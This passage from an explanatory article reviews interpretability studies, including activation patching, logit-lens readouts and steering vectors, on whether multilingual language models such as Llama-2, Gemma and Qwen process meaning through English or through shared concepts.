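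In another comparison, they read out the top token at the layer where the linear map starts and translated it with Google Translate. In Llama-2 this is layer 30, where the switch to the target language has already begun. Only 13.9 per cent of the answers were correct, compared with 76.1 per cent for the linear map from the same layer. Accuracy also fell in English, from 81.4 to 43.1 per cent, where no translation was needed, so the switch can't be the whole explanation. A single token is often only part of a name, and the right answer may rank second or third. Failing to recover the answer with this method is therefore weak evidence that the hidden state didn't contain it.

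### Errors that arise earlier

In the multiple-choice tests that Lim and colleagues used, the model only has to answer with a letter, so it can't fail because it doesn't know how to write a word in Swahili. Accuracy still varied widely between languages. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 51.7 per cent on reading comprehension in 122 languages, with a standard deviation of 17.9 points. These differences must arise while the model reads the question or works out the answer.

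Lim and colleagues attribute errors in languages other than English to processing in separate languages. On a commonsense test in ten languages, the more the intermediate layers favoured answers in the question's language over the same answers in English, the less accurate the model was in that language. The correlation was about −0.9 in all three sizes of Qwen2.5 tested. By this account, a model loses access to knowledge it learned in English when it does not use the representation its languages share.

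The correlation may partly come from the adjustment for length, which can make split words look too likely. Languages with little training text tend to have more split words, which could raise their scores relative to English. These languages also have lower accuracy, so scores and accuracy could be correlated even if the model processed every question the same way.

An experiment with Gemma-2-2B is better evidence because it changed the processing directly. Lim and colleagues pushed the model towards English by adding the average difference between its hidden states for English questions and for their translations. This made the model more accurate, especially when they added two to three times the difference. Pushing it in the opposite direction made it less accurate. The method helped larger models less, and in Qwen2.5-32B it could make the answers more consistent with English but less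 accurate. The reading-comprehension results show a similar change with size. The correlation between favouring the question's language and benefiting from knowledge in other languages was −0.5 in the 3B version of Qwen2.5, −0.1 in the 7B version and zero in the 32B version. A larger model may have enough capacity to store the same knowledge in several languages.

Mathematics problems also depend little on choosing the correct final word, since the answer is usually a number. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers cut the reasoning off at different points in 11 languages and checked whether the model could already give the correct answer. It often could in languages with plenty of training text, but less so in languages with little, and the effect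 was harder to find on difficult problems. The predictions still developed similarly across languages and broadly followed the English pattern, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign of a shared path centred on English.

If the model does poorly in one of the 11 languages, difficulty writing the answer is unlikely to be the cause. The model may make less progress internally in that language, or it may understand the partial reasoning less well. Giving it the same partial reasoning in English, followed by the question in the original language, would help separate these two explanations.

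## Testing whether the model uses the language that is read out

A middle layer can contain a readable English word that the model never uses. The logit lens shows the part of the hidden state that aligns with the token vectors, but later layers have their own weights and may respond to other parts. A model trained mostly on English text might represent "flower" as a side effect while it builds 花 from something the lens can't decode. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this possibility a "vestigial byproduct" of training.

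In the invented two-layer model, the state after layer 1 is (7, 1, 5), which the lens decodes as "flower", and layer 2 adds (−5, 13, 5) to reach 花. Layer 2 could calculate that addition by multiplying the first entry, which gives "flower" its high score, by −5/7, 13/7 and 5/7. It could instead multiply the third entry, which has no effect on any score, by −1, 2.6 and 1. The readings on this prompt are the same either way, but a researcher can distinguish the two by setting the first entry to zero before layer 2 runs. If layer 2 uses the first entry, and so relies on the readable "flower", the probability of 花 falls from 91 to 54 per cent. If it uses the third entry, and so doesn't rely on "flower", the probability rises to 95 per cent.

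### How activation patching works

In a real model, nobody knows in advance which entries to change. Researchers therefore often replace a whole hidden state with one that the same model produced on a different prompt, a method known as activation patching. They run the first prompt, the donor, and store the hidden state at one position after one layer. They then run a second prompt, the receiver, as far as the same layer and overwrite its state at the corresponding position:

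hⱼ(receiver) ← hⱼ(donor)

The remaining layers run as usual, and the researchers compare the answer with the receiver's answer without the replacement. They repeat this for each layer. If part of the answer now comes from the donor prompt, the stored state contained that part in a form the later layers can use.

The informative result is the layer at which the answer changes. Replacing the state at the last position after the last layer always produces the donor's answer, because only the readout follows. Replacing it in an early layer may have no effect, either because the state contains nothing specific to the task yet or because later layers collect the same information again from the receiver's earlier positions.

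A donor state can also carry several kinds of information, such as the concept, the output language and the fact that an answer comes next. Controls separate these by using donors that contain only some of them. Dumas and colleagues built donor prompts in the usual translation format but filled them with random words in random languages, so there was no task to solve. In Llama-2-7B, replacing the state at the last position with one from such a prompt did no harm in layers 0 to 11. Up to that point, the state seems to mark only where the answer should go. When they also destroyed the donor prompt's format by shuffling its characters, the probability of the correct answer became very low.

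### Exchanging the language and the concept

In their first experiment, Dumas and colleagues used donor prompts that asked for a translation from German into Italian and receiver prompts that asked for one from French into Chinese. The two prompts also contained different words. If the donor asks for "book" and the receiver for "lemon", replacing the state at the last position gives the following answers:

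| Layer of the replacement | Most probable answer | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | 柠檬 ("lemon") | Receiver's | Receiver's |
| 12 to about 16 | "limone" ("lemon") | Receiver's | Donor's |
| About 16 to 31 | "libro" ("book") | Donor's | Donor's |

"Limone" is not the correct answer to either prompt. The model gives it because the donor state already contains the instruction to write Italian but not yet the concept of a book. Later layers then take the concept from the French word for "lemon" in the receiver. Dumas and colleagues conclude that Llama-2-7B determines the output language before the concept. Answers like "limone" were less pronounced in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 1.5 7B, which they take as a hint that the two steps overlap more in those models.

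A second experiment changed the concept and kept the language the same. It replaced the state at the end of the word to be translated instead of the end of the prompt. Information about the concept reaches the prompt's last position over several layers, so the experiment replaced the state at the chosen layer and all later layers. When the replacement started anywhere from layer 0 to 15, the model gave the donor's concept in the receiver's language with high probability, here the Chinese word for "book". When it started later, the last position already contained information about the receiver's concept, "lemon".

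### Averaging a concept over several languages

Two explanations fit these results. The model may represent the concept and the language independently. Alternatively, it may hold a specifically German version of "book" and have a separate procedure for translating from German into each other language. Averaging should distinguish between them. If every state is the sum of a concept and a language, the average over five input languages is

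mean = z(book) + [z(German) + z(Dutch) + z(Chinese) + z(Spanish) + z(Russian)] / 5

Averaging mixes only the language part and leaves the concept intact. If the model had five separate versions of "book", their average might not correspond to any usable concept, and no procedure for translating from a particular language would work on it.

When Dumas and colleagues inserted this average into the French-to-Chinese prompt, the probability of the correct Chinese word was higher than with a donor state from a single language. Averaging over five prompts with the same pair of languages did not produce this improvement, so it came from combining languages and not just from averaging. They found the same improvement in five other models, including Llama-2-70B and Aya-23-8B, and conclude that all of them use language-independent concepts.

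They suggest that the average works like a majority vote, strengthening the meaning that words from several languages share. The Spanish "gato", for example, can mean a cat or a car jack, but the German "Katze" doesn't mean a jack.

The average also worked for longer answers. When it was inserted into a prompt asking for a dictionary definition, Llama-2-7B wrote definitions about as close to the reference definitions as those it wrote when given the word directly, or slightly closer. A separate model that compares the meanings of sentences measured the closeness.

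These experiments are evidence against separate representations for each input language, but they don't rule out English as the common representation. If the model turned all five words into the English word "book", their average would still contain "book", and the model could translate that into Chinese. The formula is the same whether z(book) stands for an idea or for an English word. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that more complex concepts might behave differently and that concept and language could be entangled in subtler ways.

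### Steering with English words

Another way to test whether a model uses English is to add a vector derived from English to a hidden state and see whether the output in another language changes accordingly. Wu and colleagues propose that a model's middle layers represent inputs with similar meanings close together, whatever their language, and that these representations can be read out through the language that dominated its training. The middle layers of Baichuan-2, which they describe as dominated by Chinese, decoded into Chinese more than English when the model processed English text.

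To test whether models use this region, they took the difference between Llama-3's middle-layer states for "Good" and "Bad" and added it to the states for Spanish or Chinese text. For comparison, they did the same with "Bueno" and "Malo" and with the corresponding Chinese words. They then measured the sentiment of the model's continuation. The table shows the change from the score without steering, which was 0.143 for Spanish and 0.178 for Chinese:

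| Text | Intended change | Trigger words in the same language | English trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | More negative | −0.018 | −0.004 |
| Spanish | More positive | +0.032 | +0.016 |
| Chinese | More negative | −0.026 | −0.017 |
| Chinese | More positive | −0.025 | +0.001 |

All four changes with English words go in the intended direction, but they are small. The scores had standard deviations of 0.022 to 0.040 across ten random seeds, so changes of −0.004 and +0.001 are indistinguishable from no effect. Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe the steering across languages as consistently successful.

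Their experiment on computer code is stronger evidence. The Python function "range" can take one argument, the end of a list of numbers, or two, the start and the end. They subtracted the unembedding vector of the English word "end" from that of "start" and added the result to Llama-2's hidden state at layer 17, just after the opening bracket. When the intervention was strong enough, the model wrote the two-argument version in up to 67 per cent of 159 cases where the original program had one argument. The logit lens reads a hidden state by comparing it with the same unembedding vectors, so the later layers respond to the part of the state that the lens decodes. However, the experiment shows only that the model can use an English word added to its state, not that it depends on the one already there.

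Schut and colleagues compared steering vectors from five languages in the same four models whose running text they had read out with the logit lens. They built a vector for a topic, such as animals, by subtracting the hidden states for another set of sentences from those for sentences about the topic. They also added a vector for the desired output language. They counted steering as successful if the output contained the target word and did not stutter. Vectors computed from English sentences generally worked best, even when the prompt and the output were in another language. Vectors for the same topic in different languages were similar but not identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Schut and colleagues argue that if the space were truly universal, vectors from all the languages would have worked about equally well.

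English vectors could also work better because they are more accurate estimates of a shared direction. The model has seen far more English, and Llama-3.1's vocabulary has single tokens for 55 of the 75 English target words, a much larger share than for the French ones. Averaging over several languages helped in the translation experiment, and it could be tested here too. If the average of the French, German, Dutch and Mandarin vectors steered the models as well as the English vector, English's advantage would probably come from its vector being less noisy. If the English vector still did better, that would be stronger evidence for a space centred on English.

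Schut and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues for the finding that steering with English works about as well as steering with the text's own language, or slightly better. The Llama-3 table doesn't support the claim that English works slightly better, because the text's own language had the larger effect in three of the four rows.

In another experiment, Schut and colleagues mixed the hidden states for the same question in two languages, such as the capital of Canada in Dutch and English:

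h = α · h(Dutch) + (1 − α) · h(English)

As α changed, the output moved from one language to the other, while accuracy generally stayed between the values for the two languages. This suggests that both questions share a representation of Ottawa. The models were more likely to answer in English than in the other language, but this could equally reflect a bias towards English in the last layers or English-centred middle layers.

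### English, content and target language in Gemma

Qian and Scherrer applied activation patching to whole sentences. They looked for sentences that Gemma-3-4B translated well in one direction and poorly in another, such as well from Hindi into English but poorly from Kashmiri into Chinese. The successful prompt was the donor, and the failing one was the receiver. They changed the state at the last position of the prompt, in one layer at a time, and only while the model produced the first token of its translation. Four kinds of donor separated the content of the sentence from everything else:

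| Donor | What happens to the receiver's state | Content from the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | A state from the successful translation of the same sentence replaces it | Same sentence |
| Shuffled | A state from the successful translation of another sentence replaces it | Wrong sentence |
| Mean | The average state of all the successful prompts replaces it | No particular sentence |
| Mean difference | It stays, and the average difference between successful and failing prompts is added | No particular sentence |

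For the six pairs of directions in which the donor translated into English and the receiver into another language, the researchers compared the output with a correct English translation using chrF++, which scores the overlap of characters and words from 0 to 100. Before layer 15, none of the donors raised the score by more than two points. At layer 15, they raised it by about 6 to 8 points, and at layer 16 by 28.5 to 31.8. The matched and shuffled donors had the same effect at layer 16, so the donor supplied the language there, not the content. With the shuffled donor, the model still translated the receiver's sentence, but into English, which is the same kind of answer as "limone".

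Content made a difference one layer later. For pairs with the same target language, such as Hindi to English and Kashmiri to English, the matched donor scored 0.43 points higher than the shuffled one at layer 16 and 4.43 points higher at layer 17. The difference was clearer on a multiple-choice reading test, where accuracy with a matched donor rose from 22 per cent at layer 16 to 71 per cent at layer 17, while accuracy with a shuffled donor never rose much above chance.

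Both prompts in a same-target pair lead to the same language, so the "content" supplied by the donor might be the first word of the translation in that language rather than an abstract meaning. In the reading test, it might be only the letter of the right answer. The results show when information about the answer becomes available at the last position, but not whether that information is specific to a language.

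When the donor's target was a language such as Chinese, Hindi or Russian, the switch mostly came at layers 22 to 24. Qian and Scherrer place the choice of the specific target language at layer 24, based on two pairs of closely related languages, Nynorsk (one of the two written forms of Norwegian) with Swedish and Ukrainian with Russian. They found the same order in two other models:

| Model | Number of layers | Switch to English | Content | Specific target language |
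|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 15–16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The first two steps are less distinct in Llama-3.1-8B, where the English effect grows gradually from layer 10 to 13 and the matched donor already has a small advantage at layer 13.

The evidence for the last step is also weaker than for the first two. At most 12 per cent of outputs (about 18 of 148) switched from Nynorsk to Swedish, and at most 8 per cent (about 12 of 151) switched from Ukrainian to Russian. The design may partly explain these low rates, because the intervention affects only the first token and related languages share many common words. A sentence can begin with "Det" ("it" or "that") in both Nynorsk and Swedish, so even a successful intervention might leave the first word unchanged, and the model could then continue in Nynorsk as instructed.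 An English first word like "The" makes the model much more likely to continue in the new language.

Qian and Scherrer point out that their method shows where information at the last position affects the output, which may not be where the model computes it. If a replacement has no effect, the information may still be present, because other positions may carry it or several layers may share it. They tested only three models, none tuned to follow instructions, on a limited set of languages, and don't expect the exact layers to be the same in other models. They also chose the sentences with an automatic measure of translation quality that may be less reliable for some languages.

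### Does English come by default?

Qian and Scherrer interpret the switch at layers 15 to 16 as a default English signal that appears before the model settles on its real target. This is hard to conclude because, in all six pairs, the donor prompt contained five examples of translation into English and ended by asking for English. A donor state that makes the receiver write English may simply contain that instruction.

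After the replacement, between 68 and 94 per cent of the outputs were in English, so the receiver's state at layer 16 and the state that replaced it must already differ in something that affects the output language. If every prompt had the same English default at that layer, replacing one English-leaning state with another should change little.

The results do support the narrower claim that English as a target takes effect earlier than Chinese, Hindi or Russian. Even this may not be unique to English, since Qian and Scherrer describe the early group as high-resource languages in Latin script, and one of their donors translated into German. A better test of whether English is the default would use donors that don't specify a language, like the prompts with random words and languages in the Llama-2 experiment. If these also made Gemma write English from layer 16 on, calling English the default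 would be justified.

In the same model, the logit lens doesn't show much English until after layer 16. On prompts that translate from English into Nynorsk, Qian and Scherrer added up the probability of English function words, such as "the" and "of". The total was 0.012 at layer 16, 0.47 at layer 22 and 0.03 by layer 33. On the other pairs, replacing a single state at layer 16 was enough to turn most outputs into English, so a state can influence the choice of language several layers before the lens shows much of that language. The lens can also show a lot of English when the model goes on to write Nynorsk, as it does at layer 22.

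The English in this readout may come from the prompt. If the English source sentence begins with "The", the middle layers may briefly copy that word. Copying would also explain why English function words appear here, since Schut and colleagues found that function words rarely went through English in Llama and Aya. Qian and Scherrer also have prompts for translating Chinese into Nynorsk. If English function words rose just as much with those prompts, copying could not be the reason.

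An analysis with sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a small number of separate features, also showed that a language can be easy to find in a state at a position where changing it has almost no effect. At layers 24 and 25, the 50 most relevant features captured over 90 per cent of the average difference between the related languages, but changing the features associated with those languages hardly ever changed the output language. For the switch to English, the same number of features captured only about half of the difference at layers 15 and 16. Changing selected features failed there too, although replacing the whole state worked.

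### Where the two patching studies differ

Dumas and colleagues and Qian and Scherrer agree that a researcher can change the output language while keeping the content, and that, at the last position, language information can take effect before the content does. Their results for the Llama 3 family are also compatible. Dumas and colleagues found fewer "limone"-type answers in Llama 3 8B, and Qian and Scherrer found that English and content were only one layer apart in Llama-3.1-8B.

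The results differ on when the model settles on a language other than English. In Llama-2-7B, the instruction to write Italian was in place by layer 12, before the concept was. In Gemma, most target languages other than English took effect only at layers 22 to 24, well after the content.

The choice of languages may account for much of this. Italian is a high-resource language in Latin script, so from Qian and Scherrer's description we would expect it to take effect early. Repeating the Llama-2 experiment with Chinese as the donor's output language and Italian as the receiver's would test this. If the answer became "lemon" in Chinese at layer 12, Chinese would take effect as early as Italian does, and the two studies' results would really conflict. If Chinese took effect only after the concept, the results would be consistent.

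The tasks also differ, since the Llama-2 experiment measures the probability of one word's first token and the Gemma experiment judges the language of a whole sentence after a change to its first step. The order may also depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues mention a parallel study by Fierro and colleagues that found the opposite order when models recalled facts.

### The three answers after these experiments

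The idea that a model works separately in the language of each prompt has the least support. If each language had its own version of a concept, a state averaged over five input languages should not help a model translate from a sixth. Harrasse and colleagues also found that sharing features across languages does not depend on English. They trained a small model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, and its middle layers still developed features that respond to several languages. In their models, switching off the late-layer features of one language and adding those of another made words in the second language much more likely, though a fully correct prediction usually required further changes.

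It is harder to tell whether the model uses English words or shared concepts. The exchanges between prompts show that the model can combine a concept with a new output language, but it could do this with either kind of representation. The success of English steering vectors suggests that the representation space leans towards English, though it need not be made of English words.

A more direct test would remove the English word instead of adding one. On the "fleur" prompt, a researcher could subtract from each middle-layer state its component along the token vector for "flower", then check whether the model still answers 花. This would leave nearly all of the state unchanged, since a confident reading can depend on about 1 per cent of a state's squared length. As a control, the researcher could do the same with an unrelated word such as "chair". If the model still answered 花 after the "flower"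 component was removed, it would not need the readable word. If the answer changed, the later layers would depend on that direction, though the direction could still encode a concept that lies close to the English word.

Words that are ambiguous only in English could help with that last problem. "Bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, but the German "Fledermaus" and the French "chauve-souris" mean only the animal. A researcher could average the states for these two words and insert the result into a prompt that asks for a Chinese translation. If the model relied on the English word alone, it should sometimes answer with the Chinese word for a baseball bat, but if it used a shared concept, it should nearly always answer with the word for the animal.
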